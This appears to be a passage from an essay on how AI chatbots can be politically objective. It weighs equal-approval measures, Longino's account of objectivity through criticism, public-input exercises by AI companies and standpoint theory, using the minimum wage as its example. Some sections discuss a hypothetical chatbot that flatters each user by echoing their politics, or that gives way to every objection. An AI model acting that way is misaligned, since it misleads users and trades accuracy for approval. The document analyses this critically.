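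The two studies' findings on what people want also seem to conflict. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. In the Berkeley survey, each side most approved of answers that argued its own case. The Berkeley result is probably more reliable, because the researchers decided in advance which answers were one-sided and assigned them at random. In Hall's comparison, participants decided which answers were slanted, and people may not notice a slant in an answer they like.

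### Who chooses the sides

Measuring approval requires first defining the two sides. Stray and colleagues define them separately for each issue, while most other tests, including the companies' own, use a single scale from liberal to conservative. Their data support defining sides by issue: most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the usual left-right divide.

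The result still depends heavily on the choice of canonical question. If the question is about a $15 minimum wage, a person who would accept $12 counts as an opponent alongside someone who would abolish the minimum wage altogether. The opponents' average could be high because the moderates among them liked an answer that the abolitionists hated. If the question had been whether there should be a federal minimum wage at all, the same people would have formed different groups and another answer might have won.

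The researchers chose among several poll questions on gun control and settled on whether the government should impose stricter measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Someone who wants both has to pick one. Their materials also contain two versions of the student debt question. One is about cancelling $10,000 for each borrower and the other names no sum, and a voter could easily support only the first.

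Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an issue may have more than two sides and that people may disagree about which groups should count as sides. Wikipedia's editors have the same problem when they exclude a view as "fringe", but a chatbot has to handle whatever its users ask. Including every view would make answers longer and harder to read, and including one group's view can lead another group to disapprove of the answer. A measure that only rewards coverage of all viewpoints would ignore these drawbacks.

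The proposed solution is to identify the sides from data on what people believe. If n people are to be divided into k sides, a method called proportionally representative clustering guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people whose views are close enough together. With 1,000 people and four sides, a like-minded group of 250 is guaranteed representation. The developer would no longer choose the sides, but somebody would still have to set k and decide how to measure the distance between two opinions.

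### People outside the two sides

The same arithmetic means that small groups have no guarantee of representation. With four sides, a view that 10% of people hold may get none, whatever its merits. Stray and colleagues accept this openly, since their criterion represents people and not ideas. But if the 10% were the people who had studied the question most closely, an answer could leave out their view and still win.

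Some people affected by a policy may have no say in whether an answer about it counts as neutral. The survey covered only people in the United States who had signed up to a research platform, and it asked them about deportation and letting teenagers work longer hours. Immigrants facing deportation and 15-year-olds have more at stake in those policies than most of the people who rated the answers. Even if a few of them took part, their ratings would barely change an average over thousands of people.

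Stray and colleagues discuss the related criticism that treating two sides equally when one has more power preserves the existing order. They reply that requiring equal approval from both sides favours the smaller side, which is often the weaker one. If 800 people support a policy and 200 oppose it, each opponent's rating has four times as much effect on their side's average as each supporter's has on theirs. They add that people often dispute which side is more powerful, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away. Their first reply works only for a weak group that forms a side of its own, so it does not help teenagers who want shorter hours if the sides consist of adults.

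They accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight, and they would not represent a position that incited imminent violence. In other cases, they think excluding an unpopular faction is likely to turn it against democracy, though the survey does not test this prediction.

### Whether flattery could win approval

A system that aims at approval has an incentive to please people. Maximum equal approval limits this because both sides rate the same answer. An answer that tells supporters of a $15 minimum wage that they are right will annoy opponents.

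The protection disappears if different users get different answers. Suppose a chatbot could work out each user's politics and argue for whatever that user already believed. Judging by the survey's averages, conservatives would give its answers 0.74 and liberals 0.75. Both scores are higher than those for the balanced answer, and the difference between them is just as small. Fisher and colleagues include something similar, called reflective neutrality, among their eight techniques. Stray and colleagues have a good reason to reject it, because it would split the public into groups with separate sources. But that reason comes from their account of what neutrality is for, and telling users what they already believe would still earn higher approval scores.

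Companies may be tempted by such a system. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (2025), Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though those chatbots leave them less informed. He thinks users may be torn between wanting neutral answers on reflection and enjoying agreement in the moment. He wants the model to offer an open choice of political perspectives instead of guessing which one the user wants.

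An answer can also please both sides through its tone. Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort participants' comments and found that 88% of people who liked a balanced answer praised its respectful and neutral tone. Courtesy is a merit in an answer about abortion, but a developer who trained a model to maximise approval might find it easier to improve the model's courtesy than its arguments.

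### Whether opposed raters keep answers accurate

Both sides can approve of a false answer even if nobody is flattering them. Suppose most people on both sides believed that the federal minimum wage last went up in 2015. An answer that gave the correct year, 2009, might lose approval from both, and one that repeated the error would then rank above it. The frontier doesn't prevent this, because it compares answers only by how much people like them. Surveys of whether people trust an answer also don't measure whether that trust is warranted.

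Stray and colleagues reply partly by limiting the definition to questions of value. They would use it for "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not for "is climate change occurring?" Hall draws a similar line, citing Gemini, which in February 2024 would not say whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

Value questions are hard to separate from factual ones. Stray and colleagues themselves argue that facts and values are entangled, since people's values affect which sources they believe, and facts about a policy's consequences can change what they value. If so, almost any value question involves factual claims. Their own list includes the minimum wage, where much of the dispute is about jobs. After reading Gemini's default answer, one participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." Whether it does, and how many, is a question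 for economists, but the participant's approval still counted toward the score.

Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, describes a harder case. Stray had Meta's Llama give three answers to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide: a definite verdict, a remark on how complex the matter is, and arguments from both sides. Maximum equal approval favours the third. But genocide has a legal definition, and whether a war meets it depends on evidence about what people did and intended. A court that heard both sides would still have to rule. According to Slachmuijlder, Stray warns that bad actors could manipulate the measure to promote extreme views or distort the facts.

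Stray and colleagues also reply that opposed raters will push answers towards accuracy. Opponents of the $15 minimum wage have a motive to reject an answer that exaggerates its benefits, and supporters have a motive to reject one that exaggerates job losses, so an answer that both approve should contain fewer exaggerations of either kind. Stray and colleagues cite research on crowd-sourced fact-checking in which political motives helped more than they hindered. They present the effect on accuracy as a hypothesis and leave it to future work.

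Requiring approval from opposing sides could plausibly catch errors that help one side, if the other side notices them. But neither side has a reason to catch an error that both share or that neither cares about. Few participants who liked a balanced answer mentioned its accuracy (13%) or its evidence (3%), although 150 words left little room for evidence. Participants' ratings for approval, fairness and quality of summary were also correlated. Earlier research on news found the same pattern for ratings of accuracy, so asking people whether an answer is accurate might mostly show whether they liked it.

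A more direct test would plant known errors in otherwise good answers and see whether approval fell. Some errors should favour one side, some should favour neither, and some should match what both sides already believe. Raters would probably catch fewer of them if they worked alone, as they did in the Berkeley survey. A participant who spotted a mistake there could mark the answer down or complain in the comment box, but could not point it out to others rating the same answer.

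## The view that objectivity comes from open criticism

Interactive objectivity depends on people pointing out one another's mistakes, which participants in the Berkeley survey had no way to do. For Douglas, people have to argue and find out why they disagree, so polling them is not enough. An answer about the minimum wage would be objective in this sense if people with different politics could criticize it or the rules behind it, and those responsible then had to defend it or change it.

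### Longino's account of science

The American philosopher Helen Longino developed the best-known version of this view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) starts from the gap between data and conclusions. Data may show that two things occur together, but logic alone can't take a scientist from there to the hypothesis that one causes the other. That step also requires background assumptions, and scientists with different assumptions can treat the same data as evidence for different hypotheses.

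Human evolution is one of Longino's main examples. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that men had sharpened their minds over many generations by hunting and by defending women and children. Later anthropologists with similar views took chipped stones from early human sites to be men's hunting tools. In the 1970s others pointed out that women could have made such tools to dig up and prepare plants. Both groups looked at the same stones but made different assumptions about who had used them. Longino did not conclude that the second account was right, since it needed an assumption too.

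People rarely notice assumptions like these in their own work. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, explains that usually only someone who does not share an assumption can point it out. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, and as a matter of degree. A method of inquiry is objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this view with John Stuart Mill, who held that nobody should suppress even an implausible belief, because it might be true or partly true, and even a false belief can help people state the truth better.

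Longino lists four conditions for a community to meet:

1. It has publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. It takes criticism up. Tolerating dissenters is not enough, because the community's beliefs must change over time in response to argument.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and people can criticise and change those standards as well.
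4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that any agreement comes from discussion among all relevant perspectives and not from political or economic power.

Longino means the last condition as a duty to include people, but she does not want everyone to have an equal say on every matter regardless of their training or record. She later called it "tempered" equality.

Research on minimum wages comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez shared data sources and a research design with the team they were criticising, so they could trace the disagreement to specific steps that few readers would have questioned, such as the choice of population figure. Economists still disagree about who is right, but anyone can now see some of what they disagree about.

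### Who could do the criticising

A scientific paper is public and the same for every reader, but a chatbot answers millions of people in private and in different words each time, so critics have no single text to examine.

If a chatbot says that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, a user who knows the research can ask how the study behind that claim handled population, and the chatbot may correct itself. This helps only that user, because the conversation does not normally change the model, and the next person who asks may well get the original answer. Users who most need a correction often know too little to ask for it. It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot changed its answer because the objection was good or because it tends to agree with users. A chatbot that gave way to every objection would fail Longino's second condition, as would one that never gave way, because neither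 would be responding to the argument.

Criticism can also take place inside the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which anyone at the company can comment on the rules or propose changes. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI says that people can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is much like what Longino hopes for from criticism. But everyone involved works for the same company and has an interest in its success. Levisohn's point about assumptions applies here, since the staff will probably not notice an assumption that nearly all of them share.

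Users, academics, journalists, rival developers and government officials outside the company differ enough to notice one another's assumptions and the company's. They can publish criticisms, but only the company has the authority to act on them. The most plausible community is therefore the company and the public together, discussing the company's rules, its tests and samples of its model's answers. How well that community meets Longino's conditions depends largely on what the company has to do when somebody criticises it.

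### Whether models can criticise one another

A developer could automate the criticism by having one copy of a model attack an answer drafted by another, or by having models from several companies debate the question. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a related method already used in training, in which a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle.

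A model can offer real criticism, even of its own writing. When Grok graded encyclopedia articles, it found more bias in Grokipedia, which Grok had written, than in Wikipedia. A second pass can catch a loaded word or a missing argument even when the same model made the mistake.

AI models that criticize one another's answers are much less likely to catch faults that come from an assumption they all share than to catch other faults. Suppose each of five critics misses 30% of the faults in a set of political answers. If they miss faults independently, all five miss the same fault only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose that 20% of the faults come from an assumption all five share, so they all miss those, and that each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each critic still misses 30% overall (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125), but about 20% of the faults get past all five, and adding a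 hundred more critics who share the assumption would not bring that below 20%.

Ceron and colleagues found that political stances agreed closely across their collections of training text, so language models probably share many assumptions. A developer could widen the range of views by telling one model to argue for employers and another for low-paid workers, and capable models may well find objections that no person has raised. The developer would still choose the parties, the question and the judge, and could ignore the outcome. Such debates are a good way to find faults early, but they would count towards interactive objectivity only if outsiders could read them and object to how the developer ran them.

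### Published rules, revisions and complaints

Public standards are the condition that AI companies come closest to meeting. The critique *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists several benefits of publishing rules for a model's behavior, even bad rules. People can debate how the model should behave, propose specific changes, and tell whether a strange answer was intended. OpenAI also says that published rules help people tell bugs from intended behavior, and that they constrain the company because it has to make any change explicit.

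That constraint covers only what the company publishes. OpenAI says the Model Spec does not record every internal policy distinction or all of its training. It has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, but critics can't check this without seeing those messages. Critics also can't examine the unpublished parts of Claude's system prompt.

OpenAI collects criticism through feedback forms, published critiques and public-input exercises, and it has released test scenarios that outsiders can use to see how it checks its models against its rules. The White House budget office requires companies that sell AI to the government to give users a way to report bad answers. But a complaint form is a poor substitute for a scientific journal, because nobody else can read the complaint, add evidence to it, or see whether the company replied.

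Uptake is harder to establish. OpenAI said that it based its February 2025 revision partly on external feedback, and in 2026 it said that public feedback had led to many changes since the first edition. Outsiders can compare editions and see, for example, that OpenAI dropped its early rule against trying to change people's minds. But they can't tell from the comparison whose argument persuaded the company, or which objections it heard and rejected. Uptake is easier to trace in the General Services Administration's contract clause, because the final version mostly avoids a phrase that commenters had criticised.

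### Two exercises in public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) notes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people for their views. Anthropic did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an exercise described in the same paper. OpenAI did so later and described its exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025).

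| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | American adults who had some familiarity with AI | People living in 19 countries who could read English |
| Task | Vote on proposed rules and suggest others | Rank four answers to each prompt and explain why |
| Choice of material | Anthropic and its partner supplied 21 opening statements, and the partner moderated the rest | OpenAI chose the prompts |
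| Use of the results | Rules for training a small experimental model | Proposed changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half the ideas in the resulting rules overlapped with those in the company's own rules, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity. One was to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation".

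The software sorted participants into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only statements with enough support in both, which removed the most contested ones. For example, it dropped a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, as well as one that was roughly the reverse. Such statements are among the most valuable for Longino's purposes, since each group may have noticed something that the other takes for granted. Voting also doesn't require anyone to answer an objection, so the exercise was closer to concordant objectivity than to interactive objectivity.

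To test the effect of the public's rules, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their rules. The model with the public's rules showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories tested. The two models were politically similar, and both gave survey answers slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Anthropic said that training both on the same prompts was likely a mistake, because some of the prompts may have had little to do with the public's rules. Still, the result suggests that people can win an argument about the rules without changing the model's politics much.

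OpenAI's participants ranked answers without reading the Model Spec, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying it. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity and honesty, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the same rules differently, so the 80% partly reflects the choice of model.

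The written explanations were closer than votes to what Longino has in mind, because they gave OpenAI reasons to consider. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the explanations into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company then published both the proposals it accepted and those it turned down, which counts in its favour because a company can take up criticism without agreeing with it.

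OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reports that one proposal OpenAI rejected was to allow tailored political content, which participants had supported. OpenAI had a serious reason. It was concerned about targeted persuasion on a very large scale, a danger that participants could not see when comparing answers to one prompt at a time. But the case also shows that the public's influence has limits. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a ban on helping with targeted political manipulation among the platform rules, which take priority over anything that developers or users say. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules at that level.

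OpenAI did not show its final proposals to the participants, so none of them could say that it had misunderstood them. It lists this among the limits of the exercise, and accepts that a process with many automated steps may not give its rules enough legitimacy. But it released the data, so other researchers can look for objections it missed.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can criticise a company without an invitation. NewsGuard's test of election sources and the Dewey Square Group's test of voting information both produced figures that a company would find hard to ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by disputing parts of the voting results, but nobody was responsible for deciding who was right. Hickok's organisation had less success. It gave the White House budget office examples of Grok's answers, but the government kept expanding its use of the model.

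The General Services Administration can compel a response because it can suspend a model. But secret tests like those its June draft allowed fail Longino's third condition, because neither the company nor the public can dispute a standard they have not seen. A company that changed its model only to keep a contract would also be yielding to economic power, which her fourth condition rules out as a source of agreement.

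An auditor could examine how a company handles criticism as well as its model's answers. In *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems*, Lari examines how macroeconomics handles criticism. After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists attacked the field's dominant models. Lari instead used Longino's conditions to assess its institutions, and concluded that they do not adequately support criticism of established beliefs and practices.

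The same approach would suit an AI company. An auditor could sample the past year's objections to its political answers and record which got a reply, whether any rule changed as a result, and whether the new rule changed the model's answers. Outsiders cannot do this unless the company lets them see the objections. Of the things current practice lacks, a public record of this kind would probably help most, followed by an independent reviewer to judge whether the company's replies are adequate.

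### Whether criticism leads to truth

The philosopher Karyn Freedman objected in 2009 that what Longino calls objectivity amounts to agreement on a community's own standards, which is not the same as truth. Levisohn makes the related objection that people think a theory is correct because of how the world is, not because they admire the scientists' openness.

Levisohn's example is the dispute over AIDS in South Africa around 2000. President Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted that HIV causes the disease, as a few dissident researchers did. He gave up that position under pressure from international agencies. As Levisohn reads Longino, mainstream scientists made their community, and therefore their theory, less objective by excluding the dissidents. Yet the theory was correct, and lives depended on it.

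Longino can answer part of this objection. She holds that observations and experiments are the firmest grounds for judging a theory, so agreement alone does not settle a question. Her fourth condition does not give untrained or discredited critics the same authority as everyone else. A community that has listened to the dissidents and answered them with evidence has met her conditions, and a chatbot that relies on that community's work can say plainly that HIV causes AIDS.

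A defender can also argue that criticism makes true conclusions more probable, because errors are more likely to be noticed when people who do not share them can object. Levisohn does not think Longino argues this way, but it is the more defensible position. On this view, interactive objectivity is a reason to rely on an answer but does not guarantee that the answer is true.

Freedman's point about local standards is harder to answer. An American company and its American critics could satisfy all four conditions among themselves and still not notice that a model had shifted towards their own country's side, as Bladon and Bent found most models do. The remedy is to bring in critics from other countries, but some assumptions may be so widespread that nobody would question them.

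### Shared standards and different people

Douglas points out that a discussion's need for some common ground conflicts with its need for different kinds of people. If the requirements for joining are too strict, the participants will be alike and may share a bias, but without any requirements they may not be able to argue productively.

Both public-input exercises had this problem. In pilot tests, Anthropic found that people who knew little about AI were confused and wrote off-topic statements. It therefore admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, which excluded many people who take little interest in it but may still be affected by chatbots. OpenAI required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

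How much technical knowledge a critic needs can depend on the complaint. A user needs none to report that an answer about the minimum wage ignored her reason for opposing it, but someone who claims that the training method caused the omission needs a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that putting scientific results to democratic approval may not make them more reliable. A similar distinction helps with this worry, because a company can ask the public whether an answer should cover effects on small businesses without asking it to vote on how large those effects are.

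Shared standards can also protect a community from criticism it ought to hear. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, finds that two principles in Longino's work conflict. A community has to answer only criticism that bears on its goals, but its goals should also be open to criticism. Feminist economists, for example, complain that mainstream economics neglects unpaid work such as housework and raising children. Mainstream economists can reply, by the first principle, that they aren't trying to explain unpaid work, but by the second they should still answer the critics.

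Lari's solution is to separate two discussions. Economists working on a model of a market can set the complaint aside, but they have to answer it in a discussion about what economics should study, where critics can appeal to the broader goals of science. The same distinction applies to AI companies. If someone complains that a chatbot should openly support a higher minimum wage, reviewers applying a neutrality rule can leave the complaint out of their scoring because it doesn't help them apply the rule. The company should still answer the complaint when it reconsiders the rule.

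### Racist and bad-faith critics

If objectivity requires critics with different assumptions, a community that seeks out feminists and anti-racists seems obliged to seek out sexists and racists too. Hicks (2023) calls this the "Nazi Problem" and credits it to the philosopher Natalia Baeza.

One reply is that a person who denies that women are men's equals cannot sincerely follow a rule of equal authority, so the community can exclude him. Hicks objects that this would also exclude feminists who believe that some social positions give people better knowledge than others. Another reply, which Douglas offered in 2023, is that anyone who takes part in an inquiry has to respond to criticism, and people whose minds are made up cannot do so for long. Once it is clear that they are only pretending to inquire, the others may ignore them.

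Hicks is not satisfied, because a racist who was open-minded and answered his critics would still qualify. Behaviour genetics suggests that this is a practical worry. Researchers on race and intelligence have responded to some technical criticism of their methods, but their field has deflected criticism of its values. The technical responses give them a thin basis for saying that they listen. An AI company could do the same by correcting every factual error that critics report and ignoring every complaint about framing.

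Hicks concludes that Nazis should be excluded because their values are odious, however politely they argue. This seems right, but it means that a community has to make some moral judgements before the criticism starts. Anthropic's partner made one when it removed hateful statements before participants could vote on them. Anthropic published the criteria and admitted that reasonable people could disagree with some of the decisions, so the moderation was open to criticism too. A company can also exclude people from a panel and still consider what they say. If a racist correctly reports that a chatbot has misquoted a crime statistic, for example, the company should correct it.

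### Organised pressure

Organised groups could take over the process without breaking any of its rules. Suppose an employers' association sends 10,000 copies of one complaint about a chatbot's answers on the minimum wage, and low-paid workers send 50 different complaints. A company that counted complaints would give more weight to the association. On Longino's account, a complaint matters for the argument it makes, so the 10,000 copies would count as one.

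Anthropic did something similar when it merged duplicate statements, partly to avoid arbitrarily giving some ideas extra weight. The team was unsure whether this was right, since keeping the duplicates would have reflected majority opinion better. Merging also doesn't correct for differences in skill, because an association with economists and lawyers can write 50 distinct, well-argued complaints, which most people who work two jobs can't do.

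A company could reduce this advantage by publishing who sent each complaint, and by paying a random sample of people for the time they spend examining answers and objecting to them. The sample would include some low-paid workers who would never have written to an AI company. The company would still have to decide whether their objections should count for more than other people's on the subject of low pay.

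## The view that some social positions reveal what others miss

Standpoint theorists would give special attention to low-paid workers' objections about low pay. They think people who live on low wages are well placed to notice things that economists and AI developers miss. Longino wants critics to have equal authority, whereas standpoint theorists identify in advance some people whose views are worth seeking.

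### What standpoint theorists claim

*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces the idea to Hegel, who thought that the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and Engels applied the idea to workers under capitalism, and in the 1970s several feminists applied it to women.

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock modelled her "feminist standpoint" on Marx's account of workers. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, rejected the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere, and argued that all knowledge is "situated". According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), she meant that people who admit their view is partial are more accountable for it. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about the "outsider within", such as a Black woman at a mostly white university, who knows the institution well without sharing all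 its assumptions. The philosophers Alison Wylie and Kristen Intemann later defended versions of standpoint theory in which belonging to a group does not by itself give anyone better knowledge.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) says that standpoint theorists generally share three claims, which come to roughly this:

1. People's social position influences what they know.
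2. On some subjects, people in disadvantaged positions can know more than others.
3. They gain this advantage only by reaching a standpoint, a critical understanding of their position that people usually work out together.

Few people would deny that social position influences what people know. A landlord and a tenant, for example, know different things about the same building. The claim that being disadvantaged helps people see what others miss is more controversial, because disadvantaged people often have less education and less access to data.

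Following the sociologist Dorothy Smith, Harding explains that women did most of the cleaning, nursing and child-raising, which left men in ruling groups free for abstract work. The better women did their work, the less those men noticed that it was work. Some sociobiologists attributed it to women's natural altruism. A sociologist who starts from women's lives is more likely to ask why women do this work and how this division of labor affects the economy.

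Harding limits the claim in two ways. Disadvantaged people's lives supply questions, but the answers often lie elsewhere, for example in policymakers' decisions. Outsiders can also learn to ask the same questions. Harding writes that even "female feminists are made, not born", and she gives Hegel, who was not a slave, as an example of an outsider who learned to do this.

### How sexual harassment got its name

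*Equity Bias* (2026) takes an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Women in the 1960s faced sexual harassment at work but had no term for it, so other people dismissed or misunderstood their complaints. In Fricker's account, a group of women at Cornell University coined the term in the mid-1970s after comparing their experiences. Once the behaviour had a name, researchers could ask about it in surveys and lawyers could argue that it was discrimination.

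Men in the same offices could have seen the same behaviour, but women recognised it as a general problem. Their position alone had not been enough, because women had put up with harassment for decades before this group met and saw a pattern. The example supports the claims that a social position can give people an advantage in seeing a problem and that they have to work to gain it. It does not show how common such advantages are, since it is remembered for having succeeded.

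### Strong objectivity and the minimum wage

Harding argues that ordinary scientific method is good at removing values on which scientists differ. If two teams with different values repeat an experiment, the effect of those values will probably show up as a difference in their results. But the method has no procedure for finding values that all the scientists share. She also thinks trying to remove every value goes too far, because democratic values have often improved research.

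Under her alternative, "strong objectivity", researchers should study their own assumptions as critically as they study their subject, and begin their research from the lives of people the dominant account leaves out.

A balanced answer on the minimum wage would begin from the existing parties, supporters and opponents. Beginning from people's lives would raise other questions. These are invented examples:

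| Starting point | A question it raises | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A low-paid worker | Do employers cut hours instead of jobs? | Payroll records |
| The owner of a small café | Can she raise prices if the chain across the street doesn't? | Prices, profits and closures |
| Someone priced out of work | Whom do employers stop hiring first, and for how long? | Records that follow job seekers over several years |

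Unions and employers' associations can argue for their members, but people whom nobody will hire at the new minimum wage rarely have an organisation to represent them. In a balanced answer, they might appear only as part of an estimate of job losses. The developer should also examine its own choices. Its model may write mostly about jobs because governments publish job counts, but that doesn't make jobs the most important effect.

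The café owner's place in this theory is less clear than her place in a balanced answer. She may earn less than her staff, but she is also their employer, and Harding recommends starting from people at the bottom of a hierarchy. The worker and the job seeker are both near the bottom, yet a higher minimum wage could help one and hurt the other. Harding expects such conflicts among disadvantaged people. Starting from their lives can lead to better questions about the minimum wage, but it cannot settle whether to raise it.

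### What this would require of an AI company

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, apply these ideas to language models. They argue that calling a model "biased" assumes an unbiased standard, which ordinary conversation doesn't supply, and that it is more useful to ask what position the model's answers come from. The training text, later training, the system prompt and the conversation each add a layer to that position in turn. The researchers do not claim that models are people or have lived experience.

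A company could disclose whose writing and ratings it used, and tell users where an answer's framing comes from. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Conti and Seele for an "AI Positionality Statement" that would warn users about biases a system has inherited. In the statement for an answer on the minimum wage, a company might disclose that it relied mainly on American economists and consulted no low-paid workers.

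Such a statement could mislead if the company based it only on what it knows about its staff. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position of a model's creators from the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model shows. A company with mostly liberal employees could aim for neutrality and end up with a model whose answers on wages lean right, so it would have to test the model's answers before describing them.

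A company could also let affected people help decide what to ask. OpenAI chose the prompts for its public-input exercise. Standpoint theorists would involve affected people in choosing prompts and in deciding what a good answer should cover. In *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, Havstad and Brown add that an open invitation is not enough if people lack the means to take part.

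Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tested a way to get people who rate texts for AI training to reflect more on their ratings. Thirty online workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. They then marked the passages that had influenced them and explained how their background affected their judgement. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and might exclude fluent bilingual people. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether she would have noticed this on a second reading anyway.

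Reflection also had drawbacks. Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination, and others wrote only a word or two. The task took an average of 32 minutes and paid £9 an hour, or about £4.80 per person for two texts. By contrast, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, paid raters 10 cents per comment labelled.

### How much raters' identity and politics matter

A cheaper option is to recruit raters from different groups and have them do the usual task. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes.

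For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven small models on each group's ratings. Training on women's ratings made answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings made them about 5 points more emotionally aware than training on conservatives'.

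The way the researchers combined ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on only the majority's rating reduced it by 15.8. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping them all, so the gain probably came from including the minority's views and not just from having more data. A developer could recruit a diverse panel and still lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

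GPT-4o-mini produced these scores for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on white raters' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' feedback, and Ali and colleagues call this an improvement. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness they shared. Strong objectivity requires researchers to examine such assumptions about what counts as emotional awareness.

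Pofcher and colleagues had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent label the attitude to LGBTQ+ people in each of 3,750 YouTube comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.477 between Democrats and independents, 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.449 between LGBTQ+ raters and other raters. So party seems to have divided raters more than sexual orientation did, even on this subject. When the researchers trained a separate AI model on each political group's labels, the Republican model agreed less with the other two than they did with each other.

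Other studies find that background explains little. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found that gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's judgments of whether tweets were sexist. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed two full collections of ratings of hateful or offensive comments and found that no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own. The words in a comment mattered more, and their effect sometimes depended on the rater. In one collection, hateful words influenced older raters more strongly.

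Combinations of traits may reveal more than single traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that such combinations contribute substantially to explaining why raters disagree. But *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation.

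The small effects in these studies do not refute standpoint theory, because the studies measured social positions, and the theory says that a position alone does not give anyone a standpoint. The small effects do suggest that a developer can't get the benefits just by filling demographic quotas.

Large effects would not confirm the theory either, since two groups can disagree even when neither knows more than the other. A better test would be to ask low-paid workers, small employers, job seekers and economists to predict the effects of a wage increase before it happened. If the workers predicted cuts in hours more accurately, that would be evidence of an advantage on that subject.

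### The bias paradox

If every view is partial, it is unclear why anyone should prefer some views to others. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. A critic who says that well-paid economists have a distorted view of low pay seems to be comparing their view with an undistorted one. But if nobody has an undistorted view, the low-paid worker's view is partial too.

Harding replies that some views are more partial than others. She gives reasons for thinking that certain positions are better starting points for studying certain subjects, and says that critics have to defeat those reasons. She also denies that each group has its own truth. Feminist researchers and the scientists they criticise often contradict each other, as people do when one says the Earth is round and another says it is flat. Kukla (2008) similarly understands objectivity as accountability to what is real, and says standpoint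 theorists hold that some standpoints give better access to it than others.

This reply works well when people can check the result. If a worker suspects that employers respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting hours, she and the employers can both check payroll records, and neither needs a neutral standpoint to do so.

This view works less well for values. Suppose a worker says that decent pay matters more than a few lost jobs, and a job seeker says he would rather have a badly paid job than none. No records could show that one of them sees the matter more clearly. Calling one opinion "less distorted" would probably just mean agreeing with it.

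### Disagreement within groups

Critics also accuse standpoint theorists of assuming that all members of a group, such as women or low-paid workers, see the same things. Harding answers that there is no typical woman's life, and that women divided by race, class and religion have produced conflicting feminist theories. She quotes Collins, who believed that Black feminist thought needed Black women at its centre but could not flourish in isolation from other groups.

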